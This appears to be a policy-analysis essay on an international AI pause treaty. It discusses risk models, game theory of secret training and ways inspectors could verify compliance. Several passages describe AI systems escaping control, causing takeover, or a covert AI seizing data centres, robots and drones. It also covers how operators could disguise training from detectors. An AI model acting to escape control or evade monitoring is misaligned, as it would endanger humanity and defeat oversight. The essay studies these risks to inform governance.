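During a race, the leader gives 5% of its compute to safety research. A year of this reduces the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would otherwise be. During a pause, the leader also moves the half of its compute that it had used for capability research to safety research. By Gan's formulas, it then learns about safety 2.2 times as fast, and a year reduces later hazard to about 11%. Total risk falls by less than that, partly because developers restart with more compute, so they finish sooner and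 learn less along the way. The follower's slower safety research also limits the benefit.

Of the 80% risk when both countries race, 67 points come from the leader's systems and 13 from the follower's. Pauses that both countries keep have these results (a dash marks a combination for which Gan gives no figure):

| Policy | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff, both countries finish |
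|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 80% | 87% | 99% |
| 12-month pause | 27% | – | – |
| 24-month pause | 7% | 26% | 79% |
| 36-month pause | 2.3% | 10.3% | – |

In the baseline, the first year of the pause removes 53 percentage points of risk, the second 20 and the third between 4 and 5. A fourth year would lower the risk only from 2.3% to 1.5%. If other causes of extinction carried a risk of 1% per year, that fourth year would add slightly more risk than it removed. At least in this model, the leader could get most of the first year's benefit by pausing alone, but the later years require the follower to stop as well.

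### What happens to the country that finishes second

The low figures for a pause depend on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme. The model includes no mechanism for this. If both countries carry on until they finish, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race. The pause then removes 20 percentage points of risk instead of 73.

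The difference comes from the follower, which resumes after the pause with weaker safety knowledge and is still passing through the most dangerous levels of capability after the leader has finished.

A leader with expert-level AI might end this danger peacefully by sharing safety methods or by helping to defend against AI systems that escape control. It might also use force, but forcing a nuclear power to abandon its AI programme could start the war that Katzke and Futerman fear, replacing one existential risk with another.

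A treaty could make the assumption more realistic by setting terms for the period after the pause. For example, both countries might agree to share safety methods before either resumes. Gan tests a related term that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader during the pause. With a 36-month pause, the requirement lowers the risk from 2.3% to 1.6%.

The benefit is much larger when the follower's danger persists. If only the leader pauses, for 12 months, and both countries then finish, the risk falls from 94% to 62% when the follower learns about safety at the leader's ordinary rate rather than half that rate. A treaty that stops training but does nothing for the weaker side's safety work could leave most of the danger in place.

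### Slower progress and lower danger

Gan also runs the model with a takeoff period of 36 months. The leader's own risk at full speed stays at 75% by assumption, but the risk of a race rises to 87%. A 36-month pause leaves a total risk of 10.3%, of which 8.9 points come from the follower's systems. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research lowers the total to 1.5%. A slower takeoff therefore makes a pause of a given length less effective and the follower's safety work more important.

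Another variant lowers the leader's full-speed risk from 75% to 25%, which makes the risk of a race 28%. Reducing Gan's hazard by the same proportion throughout reproduces that figure and implies a risk of about 6% after a 12-month mutual pause, 1.4% after 24 months and 0.5% after 36. A 12-month pause still removes most of the risk, but the reduction is 22 percentage points instead of 53.

This affects how much cheating a treaty can withstand. If an unanswered secret advance carries a 90% risk, then with the baseline figures for a 12-month pause, the treaty is safer than the race when the chance that both countries comply is above 16%. In the low-danger variant, that chance has to be above 74%.

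### Where the numbers come from

The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which discusses how the United States might regulate its own companies. In its preferred system, independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company, and the government would cap it. Companies would have to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that their next steps are safe enough.

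To show how a cap might work, the group supposed that a full-speed takeoff would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. It also supposed that, without a treaty, the United States could use regulation based on safety cases to reduce this chance to around 40% while staying ahead of China. The group gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

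Gan uses the example to set how productive safety research is in the model. The model attributes the fall from 75% to 40% to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with ordinary safety research and no growth in compute, and calculates how fast knowledge must reduce the hazard to produce that fall. Gan calls this step a modelling assumption. The simulations show what would follow for longer pauses, and for two countries, if that assumption is right. They cannot show that a year's delay is valuable, because its value is one of their inputs.

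AI researchers generally give lower figures in surveys. In explaining why they chose 15% for the risk of racing, Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. In surveys covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

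None of these figures is an estimate of p₂. As Roussel and colleagues summarise them, the surveys concern advanced AI in general, and a respondent who expects governments to regulate it may give a lower answer than they would for a race without limits. The outcomes differ too, since a future can be extremely bad without being an existential catastrophe. Experience in AI research also does not make someone good at forecasting an event that has never happened. Still, the gap between 5% and 75% is too large for differences in wording alone to explain.

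In the same surveys, roughly half to three fifths of the researchers put the chance of disaster below 10%. One reason to think the risk is small is that a sudden takeoff may not happen. If returns to extra compute and data diminish, or if AI speeds up AI research only modestly, developers will have time to notice and correct faults, as they do with other technologies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, accept that these questions are open.

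Someone who puts the risk of a race at 5% has much less reason to accept a treaty, because even a perfect one could remove only five percentage points. If the treaty's risk were 1% when both sides complied and 20% after an unanswered secret advance, it would be safer than the race only if the chance that both complied exceeded 79%. Reducing a small extinction risk may still justify great effort, but a treaty would lower that risk only if it were unlikely to backfire.

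### What extra time is worth

A pause reduces later danger only if people learn something useful during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan's companion paper, acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Changing that one input in Gan's formulas has a large effect. The table gives the share of the leader's original hazard that would remain at each later level of capability, if the compute freed by the pause went to safety research:

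| Length of pause | Gan's productivity | Half as productive | A quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11% | 33% | 57% |
| 24 months | 1.2% | 11% | 33% |
| 36 months | 0.1% | 4% | 19% |

The bottom-left figure is hard to believe. It implies that three years of research on systems at the start of takeoff would make every later system, including AI better than any human expert, about 800 times less dangerous. Knowledge about weaker systems may not carry over so completely, because an alignment method could work on a model that makes obvious mistakes and fail on one that understands the test.

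If safety research produced nothing, there would be little reason to pause. By Gan's formula, keeping the leader's existing models in use for 36 months would create about an 8% chance of catastrophe. Later advances would still be as dangerous as they would be without a pause, and in the baseline they alone account for a 50% chance of catastrophe.

The way Gan models speed also favours a pause. Compute doubles every six months, so developers would restart after a 36-month pause with 64 times as much. In the model, the danger from advances depends on how far capability rises, not how quickly, so the burst of progress after the restart does harm only by leaving less time to learn. If very rapid progress is dangerous for other reasons, such as overseers failing to keep up, the model's risk figures for long pauses are too low.

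The timing of a pause could matter as much as its length. The AI Futures Project favours slowing down late in takeoff, because capable AI systems could then help with safety research and because the risk is higher at that stage. But the companion paper adds that a late pause does nothing about the dangers of the earlier stages. If a catastrophe is already likely by the time AI becomes useful for safety research, waiting for that help would be a mistake.

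Safety research often makes models more capable, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work. In its modelling of American regulation, companies put 25% of their compute into safety research, and the group assumes this advances capabilities as much as putting 5% directly into capability research. On that assumption, a pause with a large safety programme would slow capability progress rather than stop it. The group would require companies to publish nearly all the results and code from their safety research, so that none of them gains an advantage by disguising capability research as safety.

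How long a treaty needs to last depends on these unknowns. The companion paper calculates that keeping the most capable model in its scenario below a hazard of roughly 1% per month would require enough safety knowledge to reduce the model's danger by a factor of 57. At the productivity Gan assumes, this would take about 17 months if a developer devoted all its compute to safety. At half that productivity, it would take nearly three years. Governments would have to set the length of the pause before they knew which figure was closer to the truth.

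Some benefits of delay do not depend on technical safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that laws, institutions and agreements between rivals take time to develop, and that better alignment would not by itself stop a dictator from misusing AI or a frightened government from starting a war. A treaty would also let developers respond to evidence of danger. Gan's simulated pauses end on a fixed date regardless of what the research has found, but two governments that could verify each other's restraint might agree to extend a pause if the next generation of systems still looked unsafe.

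## Why each side is tempted to train in secret

A treaty can make both countries safer and still leave each with a reason to break it. A government that trains in secret while its rival complies might gain control of the most powerful technology in the world, but everyone bears the extra danger. Whether it expects to benefit overall from cheating depends largely on how risky it thinks its own programme would be and how much power it thinks a lead in AI would bring.

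### Four outcomes for each country

Each country can comply or advance, so a government faces four possible outcomes. Both countries may comply (C). The government may advance without any response from its rival (T). Both may race (R). Or it may wait while its rival advances (S). Gan values each outcome with the same formula:

payoff = chance of avoiding catastrophe × (value of survival + value of control) − cost.

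In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each government and complete strategic control is worth a further 4. The countries share control equally if both comply or both race, but if only one advances, it takes full control. A full-speed programme subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff and a pause subtracts 0.2. The illustrative risk of catastrophe is again 10% if both comply, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race.

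| Outcome for one government | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Survival + control | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply (C) | 90% | 1 + 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| I advance unanswered (T) | 80% | 1 + 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 60% | 1 + 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| I wait while the rival advances (S) | 80% | 1 + 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If its rival complies, a government gets 3.2 by cheating and 2.5 by complying. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing too and 0.6 by waiting. So if nobody checks, each government advances regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both get 1.0 instead of 2.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Of the 1.5 that each country loses, 0.9 comes from the higher risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the cost of the race.

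Gan concedes that the values given to survival and control are not based on evidence, yet the temptation to cheat depends on them. If complete control were worth less than twice as much as survival, a side would no longer gain by cheating while its rival complied.

The way a treaty divides control also affects the incentive to cheat. Suppose it froze an American lead that gave the United States three quarters of the control and China one quarter. By Gan's formula, the United States would get 3.4 by complying and 3.2 by cheating, so it would have no reason to cheat, but China would double its payoff by cheating, from 1.6 to 3.2. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger does not settle disputes over relative power. Plan A would give Chinese firms access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington may find unacceptable,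 while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

With Gan's inputs, Washington would be wrong to refuse a treaty with equal shares. Even if it were certain to win a race, its payoff would be 2.2 from racing and 2.5 from the treaty. But a government that is confident of winning and puts the risk from a race below about a third would do better to race.

### When only mistrust prevents agreement

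In a trust dilemma, C is higher than T, so a government that knew its rival would comply would want to comply too. But R is higher than S, so it would race if it expected its rival to race. Mutual compliance and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and doubt about each other's compliance may lead the countries into a race that neither wants.

Gan's example assumes a 20% risk when one side advances alone. If that risk were above 34%, the example would become a trust dilemma. At 40%, the same risk as in an open race, the payoff from advancing alone (T) falls to 2.2, below the 2.5 from mutual compliance.

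Critics of a treaty fear that a lone secret programme would be more dangerous than a race. If they are right, a well-informed government has less reason to start one, which weakens their argument. If the risk were 90%, a breakout would be worth −0.3 to the country that achieved it. Violations would then come mainly from governments that underestimated the danger or cared unusually little about it.

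Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They then argue that winning the race would endanger the winner, because an AI system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it if it escaped control. The system's capabilities would probably have to grow extremely fast to outpace every rival, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that loss of control is both more likely and more harmful if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, but they do not estimate how likely it is.

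Even if the developers kept control of the system, the few people in charge could use it to seize power at home, and the United States might lose the democracy it had raced to protect. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a threatened rival might attack before the system is finished. They conclude that neither government would want to build superintelligence if it believed the other would hold back.

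They illustrate this with a payoff of 10 for each country if both cooperate and 1 for each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government facing these payoffs does not need to be certain of its rival. It should comply if the chance that the rival complies is greater than

(R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)],

which here is one in nine, or 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that imperfect verification could be enough. However, some trust dilemmas demand far more trust. In Gan's example with a lone risk of 40%, the chance has to exceed 67%, because a government loses only 0.3 by cheating on a compliant rival and 0.6 by being the only one to comply.

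Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a government that cares about survival would race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. Racing then halves the danger to the United States, even though it creates a risk for all of humanity. A treaty would change that decision only if it lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

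The argument that fear of domestic tyranny would deter cheating is the least convincing. The people who ordered a secret programme would probably also control the AI it produced, so a president or party leader might welcome the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman describe as a danger to the country.

### Leaders, laggards and the cost of losing control

Roussel and colleagues do not choose between the two games in advance. In their model, a state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W and a catastrophe is worth −L. Four variables determine what each state does:

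- The capability gap sets each state's chance of winning if both race or both pause.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 defeat is as good as victory.
- L is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, relative to the value of a safe victory.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. As it rises, a lead or a burst of speed does less to settle who wins.

Racing while the other state pauses gives a boost. Between equals with σ at 0.1, it raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A state will give up that boost and pause alongside a paused rival if

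L ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1,

where P is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. To pause while the rival races, it must fear catastrophe more:

L ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × P − 1.

For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | L needed to pause if the rival pauses | L needed to pause even if the rival races |
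|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if L is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which is called Safe Harmony. A smaller prize or more uncertainty about the technology makes restraint easier.

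When W is 1, an L of 1.6 means that the gap between total defeat and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between total defeat and a safe victory. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction has an L of 0, so it would race in every row of the table. Katzke and Futerman also treat defeat and extinction as equally bad for a government, but they conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma because they count war and domestic tyranny among the likely results of winning. This model leaves out both of those results.

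The fourth situation, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. In one example, W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If L is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if the laggard races, because the leader is still likely to win and has more to lose from an accident. The laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. As in the example where a treaty froze an American lead, the country that is behind has the stronger reason to cheat. The model has no hidden programmes, though, so the leader pauses knowing that the laggard is racing.

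A higher assumed risk makes a joint pause more attractive in this model, but it makes a state less willing to pause while the other races. If the risk were 30% instead of 15%, two equal states in the top row would pause together at an L of only 0.6, but neither would pause alone unless L reached 21. This is because the model assumes that safety slows a state down, so a state that accepts more risk also gains a larger boost.

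Nobody has measured L for either government. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes since 2023 as signs that the perceived cost is rising, but these don't show how high it is. Governments also founded the institutes without restraining the race. The model treats each country as a single actor, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American administration facing an election every four years may make choices that don't serve the country's long-term interest.

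### Whether winning would be decisive

A breakout is tempting mainly because of the power it might bring. Suppose that in Gan's example a breakout gave the successful country three quarters of the control instead of all of it. T would fall to 2.4, just below the payoff from mutual compliance, and S would rise to 1.4, above the payoff from a race. Neither government would then want to advance, whatever the other did. With these inputs, a government would gain by cheating on a compliant rival only if a breakout brought at least 78% of the control.

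Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build very advanced AI would gain enough power to dominate the rest. They show how this doubt, along with their other arguments, changes the game that supporters of racing have in mind:

| Version of the game | C | T | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
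| Winning may not bring domination either | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation also brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. Lowering R from 2 to 1 doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, because T is still higher than C. Evidence that races are dangerous therefore makes a treaty more valuable but no easier to keep. The temptation disappears if T falls to 3, and the game becomes a trust dilemma if C rises to 5. However, setting C at 5 partly assumes that a treaty has already worked, since the higher value depends on cooperation reducing the risks.

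The first reason to lower T is that AI may improve gradually. A country whose AI is at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having many weapons, and better AI may not quickly produce more of them if progress in robotics is slow. A rival can also close the gap by theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' cybersecurity at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 would stop the most determined operations by a well-resourced state.

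They accept that none of this is conclusive. AI that improves itself might quickly open up a huge lead, but such rapid progress would also increase the risk of losing control, in which case no government would have the advantage.

A rival is less likely to steal from or sabotage a programme it does not know about. But the country running the programme must still turn its hidden software into usable power. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader argued that a covert superintelligence would be disastrous if it could build invincible weapons in a basement. But if it first needed robots to build better robots, and then chips and drones, the reader thought other countries would probably notice, especially if they had stopped building such things themselves. The reader considered Plan A more vulnerable to a covert AI than a long halt would be, because the AI could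 take over some of the data centres, robots and drones that Plan A allows.

One of Plan A's authors considered a long halt more dangerous, because a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a good deal if everyone else halted for years. Both views could be right, because it would be harder for a secret project to get ahead under Plan A, but one that did would have more machinery to use.

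Gan's model generously counts the follower as having won once it overtakes the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that trains secretly from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. This happens because the follower's own research is much slower, and once it is ahead it has nobody to copy. The payoff of 3.2 therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government can use it to coerce its rival before the race ends.

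A complete victory may still not be worth much more to a government than security. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets the value of mutual compliance at 1 and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. A government then has no reason to cheat if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the cheater wins < 1.

The value of winning would be between 2 and 10 for a government that always wants more territory and resources, and close to 1 for one that is content with what it has. If the value is 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74% chance of winning. If the value is 2 and the risk is still 10%, a 56% chance is enough. If the value is 1.5 and the risk is above a third, cheating is not worthwhile even if victory is certain. The chance of winning depends partly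 on how quickly the other side discovers the violation.

These calculations depend on what a government believes. If leaders in Beijing or Washington are convinced that superintelligence would let them dominate the other country, they will be tempted to cheat even if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right.

### Whether shared fear removes the temptation

People discussing Plan A disagreed about whether governments frightened enough to sign a treaty would still want to break it. The reader who expected other countries to notice a robot build-out thought neither the United States nor China would attempt a covert project, because both would be afraid of AI. Another participant replied that each country could always gain power over the other by building AI more capable than the level that is best for both. On this view, governments that thought AI very dangerous would agree on a lower limit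 but still want to exceed it.

The reply is strongest for small violations. Suppose two governments set the limit at the point where the benefits of going further no longer justify the added danger. A country that goes slightly further alone faces roughly the same balance of benefit and danger, but also gains an advantage over its rival. That advantage can make the violation worthwhile wherever the limit is.

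A very low limit may make the first violations feel safe. The MIRI draft would forbid a new training run as large as DeepSeek-R1's, yet DeepSeek-R1 caused no catastrophe. A government that secretly repeated a run of that size would have little reason to fear the result and might gradually move on to larger runs.

But "always" is too strong, because a slightly better model may bring no useful power, particularly if dominance requires a large lead. A country that wants such a lead has to go far beyond the limit, where the danger could outweigh the benefit. In Gan's example, it does so once advancing alone carries a risk above 34%. Fear can therefore deter a country from rushing to superintelligence but still leave it tempted to cheat a little.

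The reader answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments out of honour, even when they would gain by breaking them. The other side accepted this as a separate reason for compliance. In its view, fear determines how strict a treaty the governments want, and honour and transparency determine whether they keep it.

Another comment described a situation in which almost nothing but fear would keep the two governments from cheating. If someone discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, each government might be able to use it without the other knowing. The treaty would then last only if each chose not to for its own reasons. The commenter thought this possible but "a significantly higher bar" than the concern needed to sign a deal. Roussel and colleagues' model gives some idea of the difference. With two equal states, a winner that takes everything and σ at 0.1,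 L has to be 1.6 for a state to pause alongside its rival and 8.9 for it to pause regardless of what its rival does.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A is meant to be a "trustless" agreement, one that would benefit each country even if it expected the other to cheat as hard as it could. Rather than depend on fear, the plan tries to make a secret project so unlikely to win that a government would not think it worth trying. Whether it can do so depends on what inspectors can see.

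## How confident each side can be that the other complies

Inspections can deter a government from training in secret by making a secret advance worth less to it than compliance. They can also give its rival assurance, or good reason to believe that the government is complying. Deterrence can work with a fairly low chance of detection, but assurance usually requires a higher one. Lack of assurance already affects American thinking. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might carry on.

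### How much detection deters cheating

Gan's model assumes that evidence of a secret advance turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings per month. If the response window lasts w months, the chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−mw), so the chance of detection is

d = 1 − e^(−mw).

If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater ends up in an open race, worth R. Otherwise the cheater gets T, the value of an unanswered advance. Against a rival that complies, cheating is therefore worth dR + (1 − d)T on average, and complying is worth C. Compliance pays at least as well when

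d ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

In Gan's example, a side gets 2.5 if it complies (C), 3.2 if it cheats successfully (T) and 1.0 if its rival finds out (R). A cheater therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is found out, so the chance of being found out must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, to deter cheating. With a 12-month response window, that requires only 0.032 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average.

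Even at this level of monitoring, a secret advance would succeed 68% of the time. Cheating and complying are also equally attractive at the threshold, so deterrence fails if inspectors misjudge what the other government wants. By Gan's formula, a government that valued control at 10 instead of 4 would comply only if the chance of detection were at least 54%. One that saw no danger in AI would need at least a 70% chance of detection to comply, since it would have little fear of an open race. Nobody can directly observe how much a government values control or how dangerous it thinks AI is, so a treaty would need much more monitoring than the minimum.

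More monitoring costs more, and each country will pay only up to what it gains from the treaty. In Gan's example, monitoring costs each of them 27m and the treaty is worth C − R = 1.5 more than a race. Neither will therefore pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings per month. With a 12-month window, the costs are as follows:

| Chance of detection in time | Findings per month | Cost to each country | Value of the treaty after that cost |
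|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.032 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 49% | 0.056 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.076 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.192 | 5.2 | −2.7 |

Since a race is worth 1.0, the two countries would pay for at most a 49% chance of detection. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for up to 74%. The cost would have to fall by about 70% before they would pay for 90%. A shorter response window makes the same chance of detection more expensive, and the window shrinks as compute accumulates during a pause.

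The figure of 27 is an assumption. Inspections may not cost much. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a verification budget of about $150 million in 2022. The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. A bigger problem with inspecting AI may be that inspectors learn secrets. Gan's model leaves out this problem.

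### What a clean record shows

Even monitoring strong enough to deter cheating does not guarantee compliance, which also depends on whether each government expects the other to comply. Gan finds that a mutual race remains a stable outcome even after both countries have signed the treaty and paid for inspections, because a government that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

Bayes' rule shows how far a clean record should change those beliefs. Let s be the probability that the rival is cheating, as judged before the inspections. A compliant rival produces no findings, if we ignore false alarms for now, and a cheating one escapes detection with probability 1 − d. After a full response window without a finding, suspicion should fall to

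s(1 − d) / [s(1 − d) + 1 − s].

| Suspicion beforehand | After no finding, d = 32% | After no finding, d = 50% | After no finding, d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 23% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 50% | 43% | 13% |

Monitoring that is only just good enough to deter cheating would do little to reassure a side that was already suspicious. If one side initially sees a 30% chance that the other is cheating, finding no violation lowers that to about 23% if the monitoring had a 32% chance of detecting cheating, and to about 4% if it had a 90% chance. When monitoring is weak, confidence has to come mainly from believing that the rival has no reason to cheat, which requires knowing how the rival values the outcomes.

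A government does not need to be certain of its rival before complying. Let x be the probability it gives to the rival's compliance. If the government complies, it gets C from a compliant rival. From a cheating one it gets R if it finds out in time and S, the value of waiting while the rival advances, if it doesn't. Complying is then worth

x·C + (1 − x)[dR + (1 − d)S].

If the government trains in secret instead, it faces detection itself when the rival complies, and a race when the rival is also cheating:

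x[dR + (1 − d)T] + (1 − x)R.

Complying is worth at least as much when

x ≥ (1 − d)(R − S) / [(1 − d)(R − S) + (C − R) − (1 − d)(T − R)].

The numerator is what a government loses, on average, by being the only one to comply. The denominator adds what it gains by complying when its rival also complies. When d is zero, the formula becomes the threshold for a trust dilemma with no inspections. Gan does not calculate this threshold, so the figures below illustrate it with Gan's payoffs. In the last column, S is lowered from 0.6 to −0.2 to represent a government that thinks survival under its rival's control is worth nothing.

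| Chance of detection in time | Confidence needed to comply | Confidence needed if defeat is as bad as extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 80% |
| 60% | 21% | 44% |
| 90% | 3% | 9% |

If the chance of detecting secret training were 32%, the minimum needed for deterrence, a government would comply only if it were certain that its rival was complying too. Slightly more monitoring would allow for much more doubt. With a 37% chance of detection, a government would comply if it thought there was a 70% chance that its rival was complying. With a 49% chance of detection, the most that the two countries would pay for, a 36% chance that its rival was complying would be enough.

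That is encouraging for a treaty, but it only concerns whether a treaty is worthwhile for each government. Even with a 49% chance of detection, about half of attempted breakouts would succeed. A government might reasonably sign on those terms even if people worried about existential risk wanted much stronger inspections.

### What inspectors would check in declared data centres

At a declared data centre, inspectors would count the chips and check how they are connected. They would then monitor electricity use, network traffic and training records, and compare all of this with the operator's account of what the chips are doing. The hard part is telling forbidden training from permitted work without reading everything on the machines.

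Unlike training, inference normally leaves a model's weights unchanged. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates monitoring of changes to weights in memory as moderately feasible and less than three years away. A chip's number format does not reliably show whether it is being used for training, because developers have trained large models in the same low-precision formats that are common in inference.

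Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way to check the computations themselves while keeping them private. It would work in three steps:

1. Hardware in the operator's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each computation. This is a short string that fixes the code and data without revealing them.
2. The operator sends the actual code and data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and secured. The commitment proves that the operator has not altered them.
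3. Software that both sides have reviewed tests whether the computation followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

The commitments could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from special network equipment that both countries could inspect and that records commitments to all traffic between chips. With either method, inspectors would have to make sure that no unmonitored connection or chip bypasses the system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops an idea similar to the network equipment, using a record of the data entering and leaving a cluster as raw evidence of how the operator has used the cluster.

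Electricity meters could provide a check that does not rely on the operator's hardware. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that looks for this rhythm. When the operator made no attempt to hide training runs, the meter identified at least 96% of them from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator could disguise a run, but the most effective method they found needed almost twice as much compute to train a small model equally well. These results come from simulated power use, and nobody has yet repeated the test in a real data centre.

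Inspectors would also find it hard to use the meter to tell a large training run from a small one. This is a serious limitation under both Plan A and the MIRI draft, since each permits some training. At sites where training is allowed, inspectors would need other records to determine how much had taken place.

Some evidence from real hardware suggests that monitoring a chip's power supply can reveal hidden training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23 hours of activity. A detector trained only on examples of permitted work caught all 188 episodes of training concealed among inference, usually within three seconds. However, the tests used a model thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and the operator did not adapt its methods to this detector.

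Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training across many sites, algorithms improve quickly and armed forces want to keep their computing secret. The necessary equipment might be ready sooner, since they think devices outside the chips could take as little as several months to design and install, though new features inside chips would take years. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, estimating one or two years for Plan A's monitoring technology.

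*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), written by a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, considers three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It finds that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that identifying practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry. It gives no date for reaching such arrangements.

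The five years start when governments begin serious work. A treaty signed before they finish would have to rely on weaker checks. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends using the existing US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures.

### False alarms

Gan assumes that every finding is true and that both sides see it, but real inspections will sometimes accuse a country that is complying. Suppose that each year inspectors would detect 90% of violations and wrongly accuse a compliant country 5% of the time. If there was a 10% chance that the country was cheating before the inspection, an accusation raises that chance to 67%, so one accusation in three is false. If inspectors would wrongly accuse a compliant country 20% of the time, two accusations in three are false.

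False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a country that might lose the benefits of the treaty anyway has less reason to comply. Let f be the chance that a false alarm restarts the race. Complying is then worth (1 − f)C + fR, and Gan's condition becomes

d ≥ 1 − (1 − f)(C − R) / (T − R).

With f at 20%, the chance of detection needed for deterrence rises from 32% to 45%. The treaty is also worth less, so the countries would pay for only enough monitoring to give a 41% chance, which is too low to deter each other. In this extension of Gan's example, a treaty with a 12-month response window becomes unaffordable once f passes about 16%.

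Even a false-alarm rate that is low in technical tests would produce many false alarms across a whole country. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip behaved the same way, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for ones that persist across many chips, as a large training run should cause. A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute reading would also mean about three false alarms a day at every site. By combining a day's readings, Kimpson and colleagues reduced this to three in 2,000 simulated days.

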